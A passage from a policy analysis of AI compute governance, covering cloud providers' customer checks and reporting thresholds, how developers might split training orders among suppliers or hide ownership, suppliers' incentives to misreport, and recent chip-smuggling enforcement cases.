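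The duty would begin at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which outsiders estimate at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the provider can finish its checks before the customer reaches it. A customer running 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic would trigger the first warning after 29 days and the second after 47, and would reach the threshold after 58. If the provider had not identified the customer by then, it would have to cut off access. The provider would usually know who the customer was earlier, because customers negotiate orders of this size with a sales team.

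Egan and Heim expected the threshold to catch only a handful of models and wanted the government to review it regularly. The threshold would catch far more today. Running 1,600 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation reaches 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a company could easily use that much computing to serve a popular product, without training anything. If each customer needed at least 1,600 of the 9 million rentable H100-equivalents, as many as 5,600 customers could qualify. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP a year, the maximum falls to about 1,100. The real numbers would be much lower, since a few developers rent a large share of the chips.

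The provider would keep most of the information it collected and send the government only the cases that match a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs include a listing under US sanctions or export controls, strong ties to a country of concern, an unclear source of funding, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models need.

This scheme would do little to expose the developers most likely to hide a run from a domestic regulator. A well-known American company with respectable investors could rent 32,500 chips, pass every check and train a model it never declared, and the government would receive no report. The scheme was mainly meant to find foreign military users and give the government a view of frontier development. Matching suppliers' reports against developers' declarations would require more than it provides.

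Providers could report every customer above the threshold, as Danish employers report every wage. Heim and colleagues suggest another option, the check before access that the UN board also outlined. Providers would then have to report only customers that could not show they had notified the government, so the government would receive less information. But a developer could still notify the government of a small run and carry out a large one, so the provider would need to compare the notification with the chips it supplied.

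### How much depends on who runs the machines

Cloud providers can report the most when they rent out both the machines and the software that manages them. In other arrangements, the developer does more of the work itself, so outsiders see less.

| Arrangement | What the developer controls | What an outside supplier can report |
|---|---|---|
| Full-service cloud | Its own programs and data | Customer, chips, hours, power, traffic and often chip readings |
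| Rented bare machines | All software on the machines | Customer, chips, hours, power and traffic, but seldom chip readings |
| Colocation (the developer's machines in someone else's building) | Machines and software | Tenant, floor space, power and outside network connections |
| The developer's own data centre | Everything | Only what sellers, builders and the electricity company supplied |

A cloud provider that rents out bare machines still owns the chips and runs the network that connects them, so it can count the chips and see which ones work together. It loses easy access, however, to the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. A rule could require customers to leave those readings switched on, but a customer that controls the software might send false ones.

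A colocation landlord knows much less than a cloud provider. If a tenant draws 30 megawatts and each chip needs about one kilowatt, the tenant has at most about 30,000 chips. But the landlord may not know which model they are, and new chips do several times as much computation per kilowatt as old ones. To estimate the tenant's computing capacity, an authority would have to combine the landlord's power figures with the chip seller's delivery records for that address.

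Rahman and Tajdari say their method could work in a developer's own data centre only if the owner cannot alter or replace the chips' readings and the readings reach the inspector securely. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply computing to themselves, so that a developer could not avoid them by calling its use internal. They accept that such a company has a reason to report falsely and may need direct inspection.

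There seem to be no public figures on how much frontier training each arrangement accounted for in 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) says only that frontier companies have partnered with cloud providers to secure the best chips. The closest available figure is the share of chips available to rent, which was about 45% at the end of 2025. That share includes chips used to run models rather than train them, and it does not separate full-service cloud from bare machines.

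How much provider reports would cover depends on whether developers rent their computing power. The reports would cover OpenAI and Anthropic well, since both rent, but would miss most of what Google and SpaceXAI do in their own data centres. They would also miss most of Meta's training if Meta still mainly supplies its own computing power, as it did when Heim and colleagues wrote.

### Objections from customers and providers

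Privacy is the most serious legal objection to compulsory reporting in the United States. Lu considers whether it would breach the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, or the First, which limits the government's power to compel speech. She concludes that the government can probably require providers to report usage figures, such as processing power and duration, because customers have already shared these with the provider. She finds that forcing a provider to decrypt a customer's data may be an unconstitutional search, and that making it build the tools to do so is probably compelled speech.

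A report based on chips and hours is on the safe side of that line. A report that a customer "appears to be training" is harder to place because it contains a judgement, and Lu sees more difficulty with subjective assessments than with measurements. An authority could avoid the problem by collecting the measurements and making the judgement itself, but it would then hold much more detailed data about each customer.

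Supporters also reply that the customers concerned are large companies, while privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals. This argument applies to records of chip-hours, but not to the directors' dates of birth or owners' home addresses that the know-your-customer scheme would collect.

AI developers probably worry more that reports of their chip use could leak to rivals. The provider already has this information, so the extra risk comes from giving a copy to the government. Heim and colleagues would limit that risk by having providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Egan and Heim point to a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists. Confidential computing might eventually let a developer prove a single fact about a run, such as its total compute, while keeping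 everything else secret, but no one has fully demonstrated this in commercial use.

The objection that customer checks would cost too much draws on banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on financial crime compliance in 2022. But cloud providers would have to check perhaps a thousand customers, while banks have to check millions. A thorough investigation costing $100,000 would add less than 0.1% to a $165 million bill for 70 million chip-hours.

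When the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 to make providers identify foreign customers, it argued instead that many providers already collected the necessary information. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as not enacted. *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, suggests that the department's claim may be a "pious hope" given how much the rule would require. Small providers have the stronger complaint, because building a reliable classifier costs about the same for a firm with one large customer as for Amazon. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such costs could keep new firms out and strengthen the largest ones, and suggest that public agencies help develop free tools.

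Providers may also lose foreign customers. The technology policy think tank ITIF warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that law-abiding foreign companies might move to non-American clouds to avoid the reporting rule. CNAS (2025) likewise thought that US partners' growing unease about relying on American technology could increase demand for alternatives. The unease has some basis, since the US government used its foreign intelligence powers in 2022 to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, according to Heim and colleagues.

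ITIF was objecting to a rule that would have covered every foreign customer, however small. A rule for customers with tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips would affect far fewer, and they would struggle to move in 2026 because many providers have no spare chips. Moving will be this hard only while the shortage lasts. For the longer term, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report an allied country's companies to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the United States. They also consider selling advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar rules. This would leave customers fewer places to go, but it could hurt American chipmakers' sales, and it works only while the United States and its allies make the best chips.

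## Orders divided among suppliers and hidden owners

A cloud provider can report only the computing it sells. If providers had to report every customer that used more than 10^26 FLOP, a developer could rent a third of what it needed from each of three providers, and none of them would have anything to report. *Structuring* means dividing one large purchase or job into parts that each fall below a reporting threshold. Any threshold creates an incentive to do this, because buyers can avoid a report by making each order slightly smaller. Tax evasion similarly shifts to income that nobody else reports. The term comes from banking, where US authorities have been trying to stop structuring for about forty years.

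### How banks report cash

US banks must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. For more than a decade, regulators did little to enforce the rule. Egan and Heim recount that after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, banks filed far more reports and customers tried harder to avoid being reported. An AI authority should therefore expect few buyers to split orders to stay below its threshold until it starts to enforce it.

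Congress made structuring a separate crime in October 1986. Under U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, anyone who divides transactions to evade the report, or helps someone else do so, faces up to five years in prison, or up to ten if they are also breaking another federal law. The crime depends on that purpose, so the law applies even if the money is legal.

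In 1987 the Treasury began requiring banks to add up related transactions. Under the current rule, eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions across its US branches as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes unit, gives the example of two companies that share an owner and an address and constantly mix their funds. If one deposits $6,000 and the other $5,000 on the same day, the bank reports $11,000. The bank presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they share an owner, unless it knows otherwise, for example because one company keeps paying the other's bills.

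Banks must also report customers who seem to be structuring, and they filed over 500,000 such reports in 2023. Law enforcement officials told GAO that criminals who avoid the cash report often make themselves easier to detect in other ways. Few agencies track whether the reports lead to convictions, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

Rules could require a cloud provider to report a customer whose orders repeatedly fall just below the threshold. Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either far less computing than the threshold or far more. If so, a customer just below it would stand out.

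A law could also make it a crime to divide computing orders with the intent to avoid a report. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that the orders served a single training run, a fact that providers often cannot see. But they would have to prove the intent, and developers have good reasons to use several suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic do so openly, and during a shortage a developer may have to get chips from any supplier that has them. The threat of prison might still deter executives and middlemen.

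### Three orders with one owner

The banks' adding-up rule, applied to cloud providers, would not catch a developer that split its orders among three of them, because each provider would add up only its own transactions. An authority would have to pool all suppliers' reports and group them by *beneficial owner*, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer.

Suppose a developer must declare any run above 10^26 FLOP and secretly controls three companies. Each company rents H100s from a different provider for 90 days and uses them at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

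| Provider | Customer | H100s | Compute (FLOP) | Beneficial owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Company A | 12,000 | 3.7 × 10^25 | The developer |
| Second | Company B | 11,000 | 3.4 × 10^25 | The developer |
| Third | Company C | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | The developer |
| Total | | 33,000 | 1.02 × 10^26 | |

Each order is below 40% of the threshold, but together they pass it. If the authority sorted the same reports by customer name, it would see three seemingly unrelated companies of moderate size.

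The authority can pool these orders only if the providers report them, so the threshold for suppliers must be well below the threshold for developers. If suppliers had to report from 10^25 FLOP, the authority would see all three orders, and a developer would need more than ten suppliers to keep a 10^26 FLOP run unreported. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that even finding more than ten providers with enough capacity would be a formidable challenge. That is probably still true for the largest runs, but it is less convincing for a run just above 10^26 FLOP, which now needs less than 0.4% of the world's rentable chips.

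### What pooling needs

Suppliers would have to identify customers in the same way, preferably by a registration or tax number, because one company's name may appear in several forms. The authority could replace these numbers with codes before sharing data, so that suppliers do not learn who their rivals' customers are.

Finding out who owns companies A, B and C is harder. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the 25% ownership threshold in the know-your-customer proposal, so the authority would have to rely on the proposal's test of control. Pooling orders by owner can also link unrelated companies. If one investor owned 30% of each of three start-ups, their separate orders would look like one.

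FinCEN's presumption that companies with the same owner are independent makes sense for small shops depositing their takings, but it would be a poor rule for computing orders worth $50 million or more, like the three in the example. An authority could instead treat companies with a common owner as one customer until they show that they operate separately. Few companies would have to provide this evidence, and those that did could easily afford to.

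All the reports must also reach one recipient. Providers could compare customers directly, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. They are somewhat encouraged that the antitrust agencies have said companies may share information about cyber threats, and they want similar guidance for computing. Reporting to a single authority would largely avoid the problem within one country. But if company C rented its chips in a country that did not share reports, the authority would count only 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP and see no violation.

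Finally, the authority must decide over what period to add up orders. Banks use a single business day, which is too short to be useful for training runs that last months. If a developer rented 11,000 chips for three consecutive quarters, an authority that restarted its count each quarter would find 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP every time. A calendar-year total would miss runs that continue past New Year, so the authority should add up the previous 12 or 18 months of orders whenever a report arrives. But over a longer period, more innocent customers also reach the threshold. Over 18 months, a company reaches 10^26 FLOP with only about 5,300 H100s, which it may be using just to serve a product.

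### Can an authority detect structuring?

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to search such reports. They consider a developer that divides a run into consecutive jobs, one that divides it into simultaneous jobs with different providers, and one that disguises training as other work. Their method has four steps:

1. The provider records each large job's total operations, speed and network bandwidth. If all three are high, it labels the job "training". If only one or two are high, it labels the job "potentially training".
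2. The authority takes one customer at a time and adds up the labelled jobs that ran one after another.
3. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
4. If the combined compute or speed passes a threshold, it inspects the customer.

For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs of 10^24 FLOP or more. If a developer divided a run that reaches the threshold equally among as many as 100 jobs, each job would still be large enough to be examined. A job of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.65 million on rented H100s at 40% utilisation.

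Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably both feasible and practical, for three reasons. Dividing a run into consecutive jobs does not change how fast the customer computes. Simultaneous jobs have to exchange updates to the model, which makes them stand out from ordinary training runs. Disguising a run does not remove the computation that training needs. They claim that the method would stretch a secret run to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date, but not that it would make secret training impossible.

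This argument rests on assumptions rather than a test on real jobs. It assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can support frontier training and that they know who their customers are. The second assumption matters more because the method adds up jobs by customer identity. If nobody connects company B to the developer, the authority totals B's jobs separately and may find nothing wrong. The paper therefore shows how to detect divided orders once ownership is known, but leaves finding hidden owners to the identity checks.

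The method could also produce many false alarms. Seferis and Fist want a speed threshold so low that a developer staying below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For a 10^26 FLOP training run, the threshold equals about 1,100 H100s at peak speed. As many as 8,400 customers could rent that many chips at once, although the real number is much lower. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections to avoid missing a run, and assume there will be few companies to inspect.

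Better classification would reduce the number of inspections. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the whole approach depends on each provider's ability to recognise training, and their classifier's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs. Seferis and Fist's proposal depends less on classification than this suggests, because it would flag any sufficiently large job, whatever it looked like.

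They concede that their method would fail if developers could train a frontier model in separate places with almost no communication between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that methods needing less communication make it much more feasible to divide a run among providers, though it is uncertain whether anyone will try. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and further progress could make frontier runs much harder to detect physically within a decade. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that training spread over many small sites can exceed compute thresholds at a higher hardware cost, and recommends chip tracking, which would raise that cost further.

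Reducing communication between jobs weakens the evidence from data traffic, but the authority can still add up everything that one owner rents. Traffic matters most when the owner is hidden, because a steady exchange of data between supposedly unrelated companies is a reason to investigate who controls them. A developer that could hide both its ownership and its data traffic would probably escape this kind of search.

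### Capable models below the threshold

Some developers don't need to divide their orders, because they can train a capable model below the threshold. Rahman lists an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its DeepSeek-V3. Both are below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law, and DeepSeek-V3 is also below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A 10^26 rule would not require developers to declare such models, so better supplier reports would not help.

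The problem grows as training becomes more efficient. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 9 × 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^26 in two years. They recommend that experts review the thresholds regularly.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would cover more of these models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and only two above 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). The lower threshold would therefore have covered about 15 times as many models in 2025 but may cover only about twice as many by the end of 2028. The forecast is very uncertain, and it probably undercounts smaller models because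 it relies on a database of notable ones.

Kumar and Manning also consider setting the threshold at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, so that it rises as that record grows. This would keep the authority's workload manageable, at a steady rate of around 14 to 16 new models a year, but it would exclude models that a lower threshold was meant to catch. If the outside estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos is right, the threshold would already be 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, too high to cover a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-5.

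The number of supplier reports would grow much faster than the number of models, because many customers use a lot of computing without training anything large. The next table extends the earlier estimate of the maximum number of customers that could pass a threshold in a year, assuming they share the rentable chips equally. It compares the cost of a simple report, using the highest figure that banks gave GAO, with the $100,000 cost of the investigation imagined in the previous section.

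| Threshold (FLOP a year) | H100s in use all year | Maximum customers | Cost at $81 each | Cost at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 1,100 | $90,000 | $110 million |
| 10^25 | 800 | 11,000 | $900,000 | $1.1 billion |
| 10^24 | 80 | 110,000 | $9 million | $11 billion |

A low threshold is therefore practical if it triggers only a short automatic report, but not if every customer must be fully investigated. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones for those near the frontier. The light checks would still have to identify who owns each customer, or the authority could not combine reports on customers with the same owner.

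In banking, a reporting threshold has produced far more reports than investigators open. US financial institutions filed 20.9 million cash reports in fiscal 2023, and GAO calculates that a $20,000 threshold would have cut the number by 65%. That year, law enforcement agencies opened fewer than 3% of the reports filed over the previous decade. Yet small reports seem to help some investigations. IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) gives figures from the tax agency's criminal investigators, who use the reports heavily. In at least two-thirds of the investigations they based solely on a cash report, the main suspect had a report that combined several transactions totaling less than $20,000. Those suspects may also have had larger reports, so a higher threshold would not necessarily have lost the cases.

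An authority can also vary the threshold with the risk. Until March 2027, money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico near drug cartels' smuggling routes must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). The Treasury is considering higher thresholds for banks in general and may take into account how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). An AI authority could set a lower threshold for new companies with unclear owners. It should be more careful about relaxing the rules for familiar customers, since a well-known developer can also hide a run.

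## Whether suppliers will report truthfully

Lower thresholds and pooled reports help an authority only if suppliers report truthfully. A supplier that exposes a hidden run may lose a very large customer, so it has to weigh that loss against the risk of being caught concealing the run. The closest real-world test is the enforcement of US export controls, which require chip sellers to pay attention to where their products end up. In the main cases of 2025 and 2026, suppliers' records helped investigators, but other evidence usually came first.

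### What a supplier gains by lying

The break-even calculation for developers also applies to suppliers. A supplier gains from filing a false report, or none, if the profit this protects is larger than p × F, where p and F now refer to the supplier.

A supplier can lose a lot of money by reporting a large customer. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that 5% of what the server maker Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from an alleged front company for smuggling chips to China. Suppose a server maker sells $2.5 billion of servers to such a customer and keeps 10%, or $250 million, as profit. It then discovers that the customer lied about who will use the servers, and expects to lose all of this business if it tells the authority.

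If the maximum fine is $1 million, as it is for developers in California, lying pays even if the authority is certain to find out. If the fine can reach twice the value of the sales, F is $5 billion and the break-even probability is 0.05. At a profit margin of 50%, which is closer to a chip designer's, the supplier protects $1.25 billion by lying, and the break-even probability rises to 0.25.

A supplier that can easily replace the customer loses much less by reporting truthfully. If the server maker could resell 90% of the machines at the same price, honesty would cost it only $25 million. The chip shortage has therefore made truthful reporting cheaper, but the shortage may be easing. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) says that data centres across Asia were rushing to offload spare capacity in late November and that rental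 prices were falling sharply.

Investors can punish a supplier more than a regulator does. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Supermicro's shares lost a third of their value the day after US prosecutors charged one of its founders, but not the company, with smuggling. For a company worth $15 billion, a fall that large costs shareholders $5 billion, as much as the maximum fine in the example. But a sales executive whose bonus depends on this year's orders bears little of that loss.

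### Suppliers that invest in their customers

A supplier that owns part of a developer can lose more than sales by reporting that developer. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If a supplier with a 27% stake reports a hidden run and the authority fines the developer $1 billion, the supplier's holding loses about $270 million in value. Raising the penalty on developers therefore gives such a supplier a stronger reason not to report.

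Anthropic has similar ties to its suppliers. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in it and also provide its computing. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. AMD did the reverse, offering OpenAI up to about 10% of AMD's shares, partly in return for OpenAI buying AMD's chips. Later funding rounds have probably changed some of these stakes. An authority could require suppliers to disclose any stake in a large customer and audit the suppliers with such stakes first.

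The conflict of interest is greatest when the supplier and developer are the same company. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train models in their own data centres, so each would file both the supplier's report and the developer's declaration. The authority could not treat a match between the two as independent confirmation. Google also designs its own chips, so the same conflict affects its chip records.

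SpaceXAI is an unusual supplier because it trains its own Grok models and also rents machines to Anthropic, a competitor. It might benefit from exposing a hidden run by Anthropic, but it would risk losing payments of about $3.1 billion a month. Nobody outside SpaceXAI has the same view of its training as it has of Anthropic's.

### What export enforcement has found

US export controls penalise illegal shipments and false statements, though they do not require sellers to report every sale. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Without proving intent, the government can impose a civil penalty of up to about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. The $5 billion maximum in the example is twice the transaction's value.

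The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. It also said that monetary penalties across all export cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. In one of the larger settlements, Cadence, which makes chip-design tools, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

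The main chip cases began in different ways:

| Case | Status in early December 2026 | First lead | Role of supplier records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | One guilty plea; co-founder denies the charges | Unclear; the FBI investigated | Showed the buyer but a false final destination |
| Megaspeed | On the US trade blacklist; no charges announced | Commerce Department monitoring | Investigators requested Nvidia's sales records later |
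| Singapore server fraud | Charges against five people and six companies | Anonymous tip | Buyers' allegedly false declarations to suppliers led to fraud charges |
| Taiwan | Charges against nine people | Unclear | Required checks did not prevent the alleged shipments |
| Racks in Shanghai | No charges reported | Loan filings that Bloomberg found | A warranty database identified the maker |

US prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company ordered Supermicro servers on behalf of Chinese customers and had them repacked in unmarked boxes. iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* reports that the company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. When Supermicro's compliance team came to inspect the machines, the defendants allegedly had thousands of non-working replicas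 ready. The people who certified the sales may therefore have believed their certifications were true.

Ting-Wei Sun, the contractor who allegedly worked as the scheme's "fixer", has pleaded guilty (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, denies the charges.

The Megaspeed investigation relied more on a supplier's records, but only after it had begun. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity in 2024. In May 2025, at least four months later, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. A 90-day training run could have finished in that time. In June, US agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

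Megaspeed still received more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips, according to shipping records cited in *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* reports that the deliveries went to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. Bloomberg separately counted $787 million, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

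Nvidia has not explained the deliveries. Server makers may have sold some of the machines, and a block list that covered only Nvidia's own sales would have missed those. Megaspeed says it follows export rules, and prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness rather than a target, according to The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026).

Taiwanese prosecutors accuse a group that included an Nvidia employee of working with Supermicro staff to smuggle 74 servers worth nearly $40 million. Nvidia requires buyers of such servers to certify where they will use them and to accept in-person inspections, but these requirements are much less useful if insiders help the buyer.

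Bloomberg found restricted servers in Shanghai through loan filings, in which a company had pledged a rack as collateral for a $14 million loan. Freedom Bunker recounts that a public warranty database then linked the rack's serial number to its maker, Gigabyte, but that record became useful only after someone had found the rack.

None of these five cases is known to have started with a supplier reporting a customer. This is weak evidence about compulsory reporting, because suppliers had no general duty to report their sales, and because there is no case to prosecute when a supplier quietly turns a suspicious buyer away.

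The cases are better evidence about relying on suppliers to police their customers voluntarily. The New York Times found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance. The technology analyst Daniel Newman defended the company, telling the newspaper that it had made its best efforts in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient" and that regulators should say exactly what they want. A reporting law could spell out those requirements.

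### Making false reports riskier

**Liability for wilful blindness.** If the law punishes only suppliers that know a report is false, they have a reason to avoid finding out. US courts therefore treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A cloud provider that was suspicious of a shell company and told its staff not to ask who owned it could fall under this rule.

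Carelessness alone does not count, and prosecutors have to prove what someone suspected. A law that lists the questions a supplier must ask would be easier to enforce, because the authority could check whether the supplier had asked them. The penalties should still be moderate enough that suppliers do not protect themselves by reporting everything.

Investigators may also need more time. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), the committee voted 44–0 in April for a bill that would give the government ten years to bring export cases, up from the usual five. The extra time would help in cases that involve long chains of resellers.

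Suppose a seller and a buyer both report the same sale, and each has a 10% chance of lying. If they decide independently, both reports are false 1% of the time. If they conspire, both are false 10% of the time and the second report adds nothing. Supermicro insiders allegedly conspired with the buyer, so their reports would have matched.

An authority therefore needs a record from outside the sale, such as a customs entry, a freight company's delivery note or an electricity bill. Repair records could help too, because Nvidia says it does not service diverted machines. If a buyer claims to be running thousands of servers in Malaysia but never asks for a spare part, an inspector should probably visit the site.

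**Audits of suppliers.** An auditor would have to switch the machines on and have the chips produce the digital signatures used in location checks, because counting machines is not enough. Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal* describes prosecutors' claim that workers moved the labels from real servers to replicas, so an auditor who compared serial numbers with the sales records would have found nothing wrong.

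Who chooses the auditor also matters, because an auditor that the authority appoints would have less reason to please the company than one the company hires. Megaspeed hired a US law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance after the controversy over them became public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The authority can use past trouble to decide which companies to audit. Supermicro, for example, pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegal exports to Iran, and its accountants, Ernst & Young, resigned in 2024 over its internal controls.

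In the server maker's example, if the authority audits one large customer in ten and its audits catch 60% of the false reports they examine, the chance of catching any given false report is 6% (p = 0.06). That is barely enough to deter the supplier if it expects to pay the full $5 billion fine. If it expects to pay a tenth of that, the authority must catch half of all false reports to deter it.

**Rewards for whistleblowers.** HeadTopics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case* says that the Singapore investigation began with an anonymous warning about servers going to Malaysia, and the latest charges concern 917 servers. In the tax model described earlier, large employers stay honest because employees might report a fraud, and a reward makes such reports more likely.

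The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill before the US Congress, would pay people who report export violations. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), a whistleblower whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the amount collected. Foreign citizens would qualify, and people could report anonymously at first, including through a lawyer. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. An employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay.

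The reward depends on the size of the fine. A $140 million fine would bring the whistleblower $14 million to $42 million, but a $1 million fine would bring at most $300,000, which may not compensate a senior engineer for a ruined career. If the violator is a shell company that cannot pay, the whistleblower may get nothing.

The bill also generally bars compliance and internal audit staff from rewards for what they learn in their jobs, although they may be the first to notice a false record. They can qualify 120 days after raising the matter internally, but by then a 90-day run is over. They could qualify sooner if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation or that reporting is necessary to prevent significant financial harm.

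The Senate passed the bill unanimously on May 20, 2026. A House committee had approved its own version 43–1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the Senate bill as "held at the desk" in the House, meaning it awaits further action. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) described three chip bills in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and this bill was not among them. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

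Even if the bill passes, it will reward only reports of export violations. An employee who revealed that an American cloud provider had concealed an American developer's training run could get a reward only under a separate law.

### Suppliers in other countries

A US authority can threaten to cut off a Singaporean reseller's or Malaysian data centre's supply of American chips, even though it cannot simply fine the reseller or search the data centre. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that the department put Megaspeed on its Entity List in November 2026, so American companies now need a licence to sell it technology. The threat is strongest against a cloud provider that expects to keep buying, and much weaker against a shell company set up for one deal.

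Washington can also attach conditions to exported chips. Kasanmascheff describes one such rule, which took effect on November 19, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Some shipments to overseas data centres now need a licence if the centres supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. An operator can also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has. The rule would not reveal an American developer that rented chips in Malaysia for a hidden run, but a similar rule could require foreign buyers to report their largest customers, wherever those customers are based.

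Local governments can act where the United States cannot, without adopting American export rules. MustShareNews' *2 Singaporeans charged in raid over Nvidia chips fraud linked to China* reports that the first defendants in Singapore were charged with fraud for allegedly lying to a server supplier about the end users, and faced up to 20 years in prison. Other governments may be slower or less interested. Malaysia has required permits for exports of advanced American AI chips since July 2025, but after months of investigation its trade ministry still had not established whether Megaspeed's subsidiary had sent any abroad.

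Chinese suppliers are the hardest to get reports from. If a developer rented Huawei chips from a Chinese cloud company, neither company would have much reason to answer an American authority. The developer's payments and data traffic might still reveal the training run.

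## What the law now makes suppliers collect and report

As of early December 2026, no U.S. federal rule requires suppliers to report that an American developer is training a large model. U.S. law requires chip suppliers to file some reports, but their purpose is to keep advanced chips away from China, so they cover exports and foreign companies. One kind of report would still reveal chips that an American developer placed in certain foreign countries.

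Suppliers must also collect customer information that they hand over only if the government asks. These records help an investigator who already suspects someone, but they are of little use for matching because an authority cannot compare a developer's declarations with records it has not received.

### Proposals that never took effect

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 would have given the government much of the information needed for matching. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models, from owners of large computing clusters, and from cloud providers whose foreign customers trained large models. The department proposed two rules to carry this out, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before either was final.

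The cloud proposal of January 2024 would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large AI model. According to Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, each report would have included the run's expected computing power, start date and completion date, information about the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including past breaches. Providers would also have had to report runs by their resellers' customers.

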